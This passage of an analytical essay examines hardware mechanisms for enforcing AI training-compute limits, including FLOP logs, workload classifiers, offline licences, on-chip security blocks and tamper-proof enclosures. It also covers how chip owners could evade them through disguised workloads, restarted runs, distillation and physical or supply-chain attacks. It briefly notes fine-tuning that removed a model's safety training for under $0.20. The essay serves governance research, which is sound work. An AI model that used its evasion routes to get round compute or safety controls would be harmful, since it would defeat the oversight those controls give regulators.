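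The total covers everything that *could* have contributed to a result, so it can be far too high. For example, the total for a small model trained on one page of text from a large model would include the large model's entire total. The total can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work on messages that are never sent, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning for a model to learn from.

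Data from outside the cluster creates a larger gap. An owner could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a new session disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. In the first, the Interlock records a hash of the incoming data, and an auditor later confirms that they have inspected data with the same hash, perhaps by sampling it to check that people wrote it. In the second, the Interlock accepts outside data only after a delay. With a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a delay of three months, they calculate that reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, but the log would record the running total.

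### Changing the rules after the chips are sold

Nobody can choose a numerical limit today that will still make sense at the end of a chip's working life, so the flexHEG design lets authorised parties change the rules on devices already in use. New rules arrive as a firmware update. The guarantee processor installs the update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so no party can impose a restriction alone.

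The required number of signatures could depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a set range. Moving the limit from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP could be one such adjustment. An update could also change who approves the next one.

An owner could try to avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Under the flexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor would therefore block the chip unless it received an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. If the approvers disagreed and signed no updates, lawful owners would lose the use of their chips too. A baseline set of rules would reduce this problem.

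Dalrymple's original vision also included limits on what future rules could require. For example, no later update could have made chips report to an authority. The 2025 flexHEG papers, which he helped write, describe this as infeasible for early versions. Such limits would need a formal definition of a term like "backdoor" and a permanent, error-free layer of firmware. Without that layer, owners have to rely on whoever signs the updates to show restraint.

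### Telling training from other work

Most compute thresholds apply to training, so counting FLOP is not enough if the owner can claim that the chips were doing something else. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who reports that 80% of a data centre is answering users' queries when all of it is training one model. A workload classifier, which is a program that infers what a chip is doing from signals such as power use and memory traffic, might detect the false report.

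The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for such classifiers comes from a different task. Ansari took the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the original study is *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022). The classifiers in that study had to identify which neural network a job was training, given that it was training one.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) produced the data on a cluster at MIT, as they explain in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 jobs themselves on Nvidia V100 chips and labelled each one with the network it used, dividing ten families of network into 26 classes. Because the purpose was to help operators run clusters efficiently, nobody had any reason to disguise a job. The labelled set contained no weather simulations and no models answering queries, so the classifiers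 never had to separate training from other kinds of computation.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Weiss and colleagues divided 19,481 recordings from individual chips into a training set and a test set. A job on several chips produced several recordings, and nothing in their description suggests that they kept these in the same set, so the classifiers may have been trained on other recordings of the jobs they were tested on. The 95% result is respectable for its purpose, but it is not evidence that anyone can find a hidden training run, even on a cluster whose users are honest.

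*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides much better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included AI training, AI inference (the use of a finished model), scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

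They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. For each of 20 families of disguise, they tested a version that had not been trained on that family. These versions caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied the workings of an earlier classifier. Rahman and Tajdari think the defender has a lasting advantage because of how training works. During training, a model has to process each piece of text and then compute corrections to its weights, and the second step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as reading it.

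These results depend on truthful readings from the chip, which an owner with full control of the software could forge. The largest machines tested had eight chips, far fewer than 10,000. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) avoids the chip's own readings by measuring electric current with an external probe. This method was 97% accurate on models the classifier had not seen, and it caught at least 99% of disguised training under three of four disguise strategies. Gargiulo warns that the four strategies are not a comprehensive test. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that would remain usable even if both the chip and its host computer were untrustworthy, and finds statistical indicators of activity rather than proof.

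If a chip blocks work automatically, false alarms matter as much as missed training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. An inspector could clear up such an error with a little time and a few questions, but an automatic block would interrupt someone's forecast or customer service. I expect classifiers to be useful for deciding where to send inspectors well before they should be allowed to switch off chips. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was training a model, and most training is harmless.

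### How a threshold loses its meaning

A limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP is a guess about how much computing a dangerous model needs, and that guess can become outdated even if every counter is accurate.

**More efficient algorithms** reduce the computing needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower a compute limit over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour such a limit, accept that innovations in training will soon outdate any fixed number. However, the largest runs are also growing, and Ansari estimates that they double in size about every six months. If that continued, a limit equal to today's largest run would be only a sixteenth of the largest run in two years. It would then cover many more developers, which is a reason to raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP. But if efficiency doubled every year, an ability that takes $10^{25}$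 FLOP today would take $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ in two years, and 10,000 chips could produce it in about a week without reaching even a limit of $10^{25}$.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier level of performance with less computing. This keeps the limit tied to what models can do, but each reduction subjects more universities and ordinary companies to it. Eventually the rule would cover so many owners that its supporters could no longer describe it as a limit on a few giant projects.

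**Fine-tuning** adds a little training to a finished model. If governed chips produced the model, its log would come with it, and the extra training would count towards the same total. A model whose weights are already public may have no log at all. A three-month delay does little to stop someone from using a file that has been online for a year, and the extra training can be very small, as shown by the experiment that undid a model's safety training for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari. Only one disguise escaped their best classifier more than half the time, and it involved a lightweight form of fine-tuning by an evader who knew the earlier classifier.

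**Distillation** trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's own training may fall far below the limit even though it benefits from the computing that went into the large one. Ansari lists distillation among the evasion methods that regulators cannot yet detect for themselves. On governed chips, the flexHEG log would attribute the large model's computing to the small one, with the overcounting described above. But if the outputs arrive from outside as ordinary text, the link is lost unless an auditor recognises their source. An auditor who accepted only human-written text would also reject machine-written text that developers use lawfully.

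**Computation moved to inference** falls outside a limit on training. At the rate in the example, 10,000 chips running a finished model for a year would perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, some 13 times the limit, but none of it would count as a training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that computing for inference determines how many copies of a model can run and how fast they work, which can matter as much as how the developer trained it. A government could count inference too, but the limit would then apply to every popular chatbot.

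**Training spread over distant sites** weakens any rule applied to one site at a time. Ansari reports that classifiers become less accurate when a developer divides training among several cloud providers, and each provider can see only its own share of the FLOP. The flexHEG log works better across distant sites because it travels with the data, so two governed sites on different continents would still produce one total. Petrie and Aarne also propose delaying outside data by a few seconds to hinder parallel training with chips outside the system, but this defence has the same weakness as a limit on the links between chips. If one site uses ungoverned chips, its work reaches the others uncounted, and the total for the run is too low by that amount.

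## Designing a chip that stops without permission

However a government defines its limit, the chip needs some way to stop. If it relies on a signed command to switch off, the owner can block that command, because every message to the chip passes through equipment the owner controls. The owner can filter out the command, unplug the network, or keep the cluster in a room shielded from signals. The authority can't deliver the command by hand either if it doesn't know where the chips are.

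Designers therefore reverse the default, so that the chip runs only while it holds a recent permission, or licence, and stops when the licence expires. This is a dead man's switch, named after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the train moving. An owner who isolates the chips now also cuts them off from new licences sent over a network, though Scher and Thiergart note that a licence could reach an isolated data centre on a physical drive. Researchers call this scheme offline licensing. CNAS and RAND both published versions of it in January 2024. In another version, the "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, each chip receives a budget of FLOP and needs a new licence once it has used the budget up.

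The drawback is that a chip will stop whenever permission doesn't arrive, whether because the authoriser refused it, a storm cut the cable, or a criminal disabled the licensing service.

### From request to halt

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the exchange in the most detail:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero.
2. A circuit on the chip generates a nonce, in this case a long random number, and passes it to the owner's computer.
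3. The owner sends the nonce to the authoriser.
4. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce, and the owner passes the licence back to the chip.
5. The circuit uses a public key built into the chip to check the signature, and confirms that the licence matches the nonce.
6. If both checks succeed, the circuit adds a set amount to the usage allowance.
7. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
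8. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit withholds a function that the chip needs, and useful computing stops until a new licence arrives.

The owner carries the messages in both directions but gains nothing by interfering with them. An altered licence fails the signature check, and an old one doesn't match the new nonce. Restarting the chip only resets the allowance to zero.

The protection against old licences depends on nonces not repeating. The paper uses 128-bit nonces, which can take $2^{128}$ values, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. To find the chance of a repeat, it estimates how many licences an authoriser would issue over five years for a million chips, with $10^3$ circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day. The paper gives the total as $36 \times 10^{12}$, but its own factors give a tenth of that:

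$$10^3 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 5 \times 365 = 3.65 \times 10^{12}$$

The published total would fit $10^4$ circuits per chip, the number the paper uses elsewhere. The correction lowers the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one from about $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-26}$, so the conclusion stands. Repeatedly generating new nonces in the hope of a match wouldn't help an owner much. Even at the higher figure, if 10,000 chips with 10,000 circuits each tried a new nonce every second for a year, the chance of even one match would be about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, and that match would unlock only one circuit. This assumes that the nonces are truly random, which the paper admits is difficult to verify. It suggests giving some circuits a counter instead, so that they never use the same nonce twice.

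### Where to put the check

Firmware is the quickest place to add a check, because a manufacturer could send an update to chips it has already sold. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small signed file containing one chip's identity, a number of clock cycles and a licence number. The paper's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. When the chip starts, it first confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then checks for a licence with its own identity, a valid signature from the regulator and a higher licence number than any it has used. It records the number, counts down the cycles, and halts when none are left.

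The rising licence number prevents licence reuse without needing a nonce. But since the chip doesn't have to request each licence, an owner can collect licences in advance and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used the old ones. The chip also has to record the licence number in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie proposes using spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow only once, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left.

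That shortage would force the regulator to issue long licences. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in that time, almost two-thirds of the $10^{25}$ limit. Restarts would make the shortage worse, because a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead send a fresh random request each time it starts, similar to the nonce in the protocol above. This needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

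The owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law or, where that is impossible, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would matter much to a smuggler, who has no warranty.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2024) proposed a design based on **performance counters**. As Ansari describes it, the design would adapt the counters already on the H100 and add circuitry to enforce maximum values set by a licence. If the licence expired, the chip would drop to 1% of its computing performance instead of stopping. This design needs the least new hardware, since most of the parts already exist. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a control that an owner wants to defeat, because firmware can access them.

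**Security blocks** spread the check across the whole chip. Each block is a small circuit that runs the nonce protocol independently and performs a simple but essential task. For example, a block might route packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. If a block stops performing its task, the chip produces faulty results. An attacker would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting their tasks.

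The blocks take up little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors per block. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, like the H100, 10,000 blocks would use

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.005 = 0.5\%$$

of the transistors. The share of the chip's area would be about the same if the blocks were as densely packed as everything else. The paper warns that the blocks could still complicate the chip's layout.

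Communication is a larger burden than the area figure suggests. The paper estimates that the nonces would require about 10 kilobytes of output, which is consistent with 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal. The owner of an isolated data centre might worry about releasing that much random-looking data, because it could conceal secrets. The authoriser would also have to produce about 230,000 signatures per second to renew a million chips with 10,000 blocks each twice a day. In the published design each block needs its own licence, though a future version might let one signature cover many blocks.

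Having so many blocks makes the chip harder to attack but less reliable for a lawful owner, because a single faulty block can spoil a computation. A cluster of 10,000 chips would contain 100 million blocks. If each block failed once in a billion renewals, about 10% of the cluster's renewals would include a failure. Large training runs already recover from broken chips by restarting from saved progress, so they could probably tolerate this. A design flaw shared by every block would be much more serious.

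**A guarantee processor** puts the check in a separate component, inside a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this design, called flexHEG, and the 2025 papers develop it further. The processor could enforce other rules besides a licence. It can block a computation using the Interlock, the component on the accelerator's data path that also keeps the FLOP log.

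Where the Interlock sits affects how much computing power it needs and what it can block. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second with nearby chips, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take the equivalent of about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power. They consider the network card a promising place to add an Interlock to existing machines, because replacing the card doesn't require redesigning the accelerator. But an Interlock there would handle only traffic between servers. The chips inside one server could presumably continue work they had already loaded, so this version would break up a large cluster without stopping every chip.

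| Design | Where the check happens | What the licence allows | What happens on expiry | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Firmware on the AI chip | A number of clock cycles | The chip halts | Signed firmware and protection against older versions |
| RAND's offline licensing | Performance counters with added limits | Use up to a maximum count | Performance falls to 1% | The counters, without the limits |
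| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | A number of operations | Essential functions stop | Standard circuit components |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Whatever the current rules specify | Depends on the rules | A prototype that measures power use |

None of these is a working block on an AI accelerator. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, but Ansari's review two years later found no working prototype. The flexHEG designers wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but Petrie and Aarne's own estimate for building it into accelerators is longer. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when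 a manufacturer starts work.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports software that checks a chip's location, says that such software could not slow or disable a chip, and that a chip would still work normally after someone moved it. Location reports could still help block a chip's use if the authoriser required a report before renewing the chip's licence, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

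### How long a licence should last

A refusal takes effect only when the current licence runs out. Until then, the owner can perform

$$C_{\text{after}} = N \times r \times L$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the FLOP per second that each one sustains, and $L$ is the length of the licence in seconds. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second each, 10,000 chips perform about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a day and reach $10^{25}$ in about 29 days.

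Suppose the authoriser grants a 30-day licence on the day the run begins, and learns the next morning that the run is dangerous. It can refuse every later request, but the run will finish before the licence expires.

Short licences solve this problem but make lawful work more vulnerable to outages. In the table below, the owner renews halfway through each licence, and each renewal restores the full length. The middle columns show the most computation the owner could perform after a refusal, as a share of a $10^{25}$ FLOP limit.

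| Licence length | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Outage that lawful work can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 35% | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 24% | 242% | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 104% | 1,037% | 15 days |
| 90 days | 311% | 3,110% | 45 days |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests the three-month update interval shown in the last row. That may be frequent enough to keep rules current, but it is too slow to stop a run by withholding the next update. The approvers could shorten the interval only through another update, which an owner who expected a refusal could decline to install and keep computing until the old deadline. The approvers would need to choose a short interval before a crisis, or rely on a separate licence for large runs.

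An authoriser also has to refuse further licences before the run reaches the limit, because the owner can keep computing until the current licence expires. With 10,000 chips and one-week licences, it would have to refuse once the run had reached about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. With 100,000 chips, even the first one-week licence would be too long, because the cluster could reach the limit in about three days.

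A fault in the licensing service could stop every governed chip at once. If the service failed for two days, one-day licences would expire everywhere, including at weather centres and hospitals that had done nothing wrong. Ordinary data-centre failures are rarely so widespread. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore the connection or send licensing messages another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device. Destroying every copy of the authoriser's signing key would permanently disable the chips.

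One way to reduce the conflict is to give larger clusters shorter licences. If the authoriser wanted no owner to perform more than a tenth of the limit after a refusal, it could set

$$L = \frac{0.1 \times 10^{25}}{N \times r}$$

An owner of 100 chips could then get a licence lasting more than nine months, while one with 10,000 chips would have to renew every 2.9 days and one with 100,000 every seven hours. Most small owners would hardly notice an outage. But the authoriser would need to know which chips worked together, since an owner could register a large cluster as many small ones.

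All these figures assume that unused permission expires, which isn't true of every design. A security block reduces its allowance only when the chip performs operations. An owner could leave the chips switched on but idle, collect several licences, and save the allowance for a long run after a refusal. The authoriser would therefore have to limit the total allowance as well as how often it granted more. An expiry date would prevent this more simply, but the chip would need a clock that the owner couldn't stop or turn back. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a guarantee processor. Petrie's allowance of clock cycles is a compromise, because it counts down even when a running chip has little work to do.

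### Halting, slowing and selective blocking

A full halt is the easiest response to specify and the most disruptive when it happens by mistake. Under RAND's slowdown to 1% of normal speed, the owner could still run small jobs and perhaps find out what had gone wrong. A run that takes 10,000 chips 29 days at full speed would take them almost eight years at 1%, but 100,000 slowed chips could finish it in about nine and a half months. An authority that chose slowdown over a halt would still need to find the owner of a very large cluster eventually.

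*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* examines how a chip could slow AI work by degrees. For the paper, a Princeton team simulated an Nvidia A100 running calculations from language models and restricted different parts of its memory system. They looked separately at two phases of inference: prefill, when a model reads the user's text, and decode, when it writes the answer piece by piece. Making one of the chip's caches respond eight times more slowly cut decode performance by 80% but had almost no effect on prefill. Reducing the capacity of the same cache cut prefill performance by up to 80% and left decode almost unchanged.

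The restrictions would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Performance would settle at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles per second. The team calls the approach "workload-selective", but the selection depends on how programs use memory, so other programs that relied heavily on the restricted cache would presumably slow down too. The tests also used inference, so they don't show how much a forbidden training run would slow. If it slowed by 80%, the 29-day run would take about five months. That might give inspectors time to reach a known owner, but it would hardly stop an owner at an unknown site.

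Slowdown works best against harm that requires a lot of computing. It does less against a dangerous model that someone has already trained, because a user who waits can still get the same answer. The Princeton team argues that the delay gives people time to investigate, or forces the user to switch to a weaker model.

Blocking only one class of computation would do the least damage to lawful work. Under the flexHEG proposal, a rule could require a licence only for training runs above a certain size. The weather centre wouldn't need one, so a failure of the licensing service wouldn't affect it, and the authoriser could give the few very large runs short licences without risking disruption to everyone else. The guarantee processor would still have to recognise which runs needed a licence, and both counting FLOP and distinguishing training from other work are difficult. Every chip would still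 need regular firmware updates. The proposal includes a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would protect some uses from later decisions by the authority.

A government could combine these responses. For example, chips could lose permission for large runs within a day but continue to run small jobs at full speed, slowing down only if the owner missed several more renewals. Each added stage would complicate the hardware and give engineers another rule to test. A simple halt is therefore more likely to be ready first, even though selective blocking would be a better policy.

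### What commercial feature locks show

Companies already sell chips with functions that the customer can't use without digital permission. The RAND report, according to Ansari, compares offline licensing to Intel On Demand, a scheme in which Intel charged customers to activate features already built into its server processors. The Intel Management Engine, a separate processor inside many Intel chips, has supported both this kind of licensing and protection against theft. Petrie and Aarne cite it as similar to the guarantee processor, but its design is closed and obscured, and they want an open one.

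Intel On Demand is only partly comparable. A customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor without some extra features, whereas an AI chip without an operating licence would lose nearly all its value, so its owner would have much more reason to break the lock. Intel could also tolerate a few customers who unlocked features without paying, since it would lose little revenue, but a government trying to stop one dangerous run could fail if a single owner evaded the lock.

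Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining are a closer precedent for blocking one class of computation. In 2021, the company designed the software for one of its gaming cards to detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. Within weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a developer version of the software that removed the limit. Petrie thinks a simple operating licence would probably be easier to build than this kind of limit, because it wouldn't need to distinguish one type of work from another.

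The same kind of mistake could undo firmware licensing. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs and releases a faulty version, any chip last updated before that release can install it and use it indefinitely. A corrected version helps only if the owner installs it, and the owners the government most wants to stop would have reason to keep the faulty one.

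## Judging whether the limit would hold against a resisting owner

A faulty firmware release is dangerous because one file could unlock every chip that accepts it. Another attack might take months of laboratory work and unlock a single chip. With enough time and money, somebody will probably break any mechanism, so a reviewer needs to know how much each success would cost and how far it would spread. Five questions cover most of this:

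1. Who is the owner, and does the owner mind getting caught?
2. How long will the owner have the chips?
3. How many chips does the owner need to unlock?
4. Does unlocking one chip make the next one easier?
5. Would anyone notice the tampering, and how soon?

### The owner's resources and motives

O'Gara and colleagues explain that CNAS classifies attackers by how much they care about being discovered. Some spend little and very much want to avoid getting caught, some spend heavily but still want to hide, and some don't care who knows. Ansari classifies attackers by their resources instead. The table combines the two classifications.

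| Owner | Attitude to discovery | Attacks within reach | What the defence must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Fears fines and whistleblowers | Mostly software: weak firmware checks, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded non-state group | Wants to hide, but may work where nobody inspects | The same, plus physical attacks on selected chips | Make every chip expensive to unlock |
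| State | Secretive while it claims to comply, indifferent once it openly breaks an agreement | Editing circuits in specialised laboratories, tampering during design or manufacture | Leave evidence, or disable the chip before the attack succeeds |

Petrie and Aarne expect a firm that cheats to confide in only a few trusted employees, and to tamper with no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. But they note that larger conspiracies do happen, as at Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests.

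*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* plans mainly for a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion, and aims to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, so even a slow and expensive attack might be worthwhile. Breaking into one chip may be enough for a thief who wants a model's weights, but this project would gain little from unlocking only a small fraction of its chips. With 100 chips instead of 10,000, the 29-day training run in the earlier example would take almost eight years.

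According to Petrie and Aarne, a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort and thousands to an open one. It may also have helped design or manufacture the hardware, which would have given it a chance to plant a weakness years in advance.

O'Gara and colleagues think the short working life of AI chips offers some protection. If manufacturers release a new generation every two years and fix the known flaws each time, attackers have to start again with each generation. This does little to stop an owner who already has 10,000 flawed chips and needs them for only a month.

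Petrie and Aarne don't think the hardware has to be perfectly secure. They want cheating not to be worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances", and compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor example because it has no standing inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. Deterring most owners is also a weak standard for a block intended to prevent a single catastrophic training run, because one undeterred owner could carry it out.

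### How an owner could defeat the limit

**Physical attacks** include disturbing a chip's voltage to cause an error in the licence check, editing its circuits, and inferring its secrets from its power use. Designers can add sensors that detect interference, repeat important checks, and seal the chip in an enclosure. They can also avoid keeping secrets on the chip. The main type of security block stores only the authoriser's public key, which is useless to an attacker who reads it. Ansari notes that commercial trusted execution environments generally aren't meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version even without physical access.

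**Logical attacks** exploit mistakes in the design or in the rule the chip enforces. They may need no special equipment, and an owner who finds one can often repeat it on every chip of the same type. The best defence is a mechanism simple enough for outside experts to examine fully, preferably with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified. Aarne and Petrie point out that physical defences are much harder to verify this way.

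**Supply-chain attacks** change the mechanism before the owner receives it. Ansari considers them a more serious threat from states than the editing of individual chips, because one change at the factory can affect a whole production run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes checking the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of the manufactured chips. If someone had altered 10,000 chips out of a million, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

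$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, lists comparing a scanned chip with its intended design among the problems that still need research.

**Cryptographic attacks**, perhaps using a future quantum computer, would let the owner forge a licence. Designers can guard against this by using several algorithms on each chip, including some that should resist quantum computers. An owner with a stolen signing key could also make licences that the chip would accept, without breaking any of the algorithms.

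Physical attacks are usually the only kind an owner has to repeat on every chip. A mechanism that resists everything except slow physical attacks is therefore fairly strong, even if an expert can defeat it in a demonstration.

### Thousands of checks instead of one

An attacker normally needs only one success to defeat a computer system's defenses. James Petrie argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that embedding thousands of security blocks in a chip would reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

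The billion-dollar project shows how much difference this could make. If each of 10,000 chips had one check, the project could spend $100,000 on defeating each check. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and the attacker had to edit them all individually, it could spend only

$$\frac{\$10^{9}}{10^{4} \times 10^{4}} = \$10$$

per block. Every edit could also ruin the chip, particularly if the designers place the security circuits right next to the ones that do useful work. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 edits. But if the chance were 99.99%, more than a third of the chips would survive. Nobody has measured the true figure, because nobody has made such a chip.

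The argument assumes that the owner must defeat the blocks separately. It would fail if a single action could make most of them accept a false licence or stop checking. A shared design flaw or a disturbance affecting the whole chip could allow this. The argument would also fail if the owner could rewrite a program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes an audit of the chip's layout to rule out such paths, and random timing so that one disturbance can't hit every check at the critical moment.

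As a further defence, he proposes mixing several types of block so that no single flaw defeats them all. One type uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each monthly licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After five years, an eavesdropper could know half the secret and would need about $2^{25}$ guesses to forge a licence. With a one-second delay per guess, this would take roughly a year, assuming the attacker can't wait for the block to make an easier request. The attacker could presumably work on many blocks at the same time, so using thousands of blocks would not multiply the delay.

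Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against side channels and voltage attacks. This may be correct, but designers could make the blocks larger. Blocks three times as large would still use only 1.5% of the transistors on a chip like the H100.

The bigger gap is that, according to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the security blocks or the full flexHEG design, or tested either against physical attacks, as of April 2026. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions current security products from Tamper Sec and Earendil, but its author is unsure how they compare with what CNAS had in mind. In a convincing test, independent attackers with a realistic budget would try to unlock manufactured chips, and the results would include the cost of unlocking both the first chip and the hundredth. If unlocking the hundredth cost almost nothing, Petrie's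 claim would be wrong for that design.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to alter it. Hardware is tamper-evident if an attack may succeed but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that it happened. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, an early proposal, called for mechanisms that would resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries". In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though Petrie and Aarne couldn't estimate the cost per device.

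Ansari argues that governance hardware should not aim for perfect resistance. He prefers the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence that a state has misused nuclear material. A state that attacked its own chips would leave traces, and other states could respond. Aarne and Petrie similarly assume that the threat of retaliation can deter attacks that others can detect.

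This argument is persuasive for chips that inspectors can visit. It doesn't work for an unknown foreign site, where a hardware block would add most, because nobody would be there to see the broken seal. Evidence of tampering also wouldn't deter an owner who openly defies an agreement. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but think that a guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart describe this as tamper evidence with enforcement built in. They rate its feasibility as "medium" and estimate that it would take one to five years.

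The enclosure could destroy the chip by sending a surge of voltage through it, permanently changing tiny built-in connections, or heating it with a small amount of heat-producing material. Its sensors would need a battery so that an owner couldn't disable them by cutting the power. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip. Even if each enclosure averaged one false alarm per century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 100 a year.

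Small devices of this sort already exist. Petrie and Aarne found four cryptographic processors certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, a US security standard, and knew of no public report of anyone breaking them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. AI accelerators are harder to seal because each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across it.

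Repairs are another difficulty. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians can't open an enclosure that holds many chips, one broken component could put all of them out of use. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, but this costs more and works better with some network layouts than others. Smaller enclosures would reduce the loss from each failure, but engineers would have to fit them more closely to each type of chip.

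### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy gives the broadest view of what a government could use now. He reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026, combined those that overlapped, and arrived at 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rated the maturity of each on a four-level scale, adapted from the nine-point scale engineers use for technologies. Where sources disagreed, he used the more cautious rating.

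| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | Refusal by cloud providers, export controls, on-site inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, registers of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP counters on chips, off-switches, remote disablement |
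| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Limits on links between chips that are built into the chips themselves, runs that need several parties' signatures |

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, agreements between two states, multilateral treaties and self-regulation by industry. His main finding is that the hardware a treaty would need most, including off-switches and FLOP counters, is among the least mature. Treaties also need on-site inspection, but states can already do that. Domestic regulators can rely mostly on measures that exist today. This fits the earlier comparison, in which a hardware block added little at a known domestic site.

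The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, which no expert panel checked, and secret work by governments or chip companies could be further ahead. At least one rating has a weak basis. He considers workload classification deployable where owners cooperate, partly because of the 95% accuracy figure, but that figure came from a study that did not try to separate AI training from other computing. The low rating for off-switches is better supported, because a single public prototype would overturn it and none has appeared.

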